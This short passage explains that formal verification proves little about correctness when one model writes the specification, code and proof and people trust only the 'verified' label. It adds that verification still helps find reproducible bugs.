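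Verification loses most of its value as evidence of correctness when one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and people see only the word "verified". The proof still shows that the code meets the specification, but nobody knows whether the specification describes what they need. If the team also stops testing and reviewing because of the label, it may end up with more faults than it would have had without the proof. Verification is still useful for finding bugs, because a developer can reproduce a crash and fix it even if the specification that led to its discovery was wrong.
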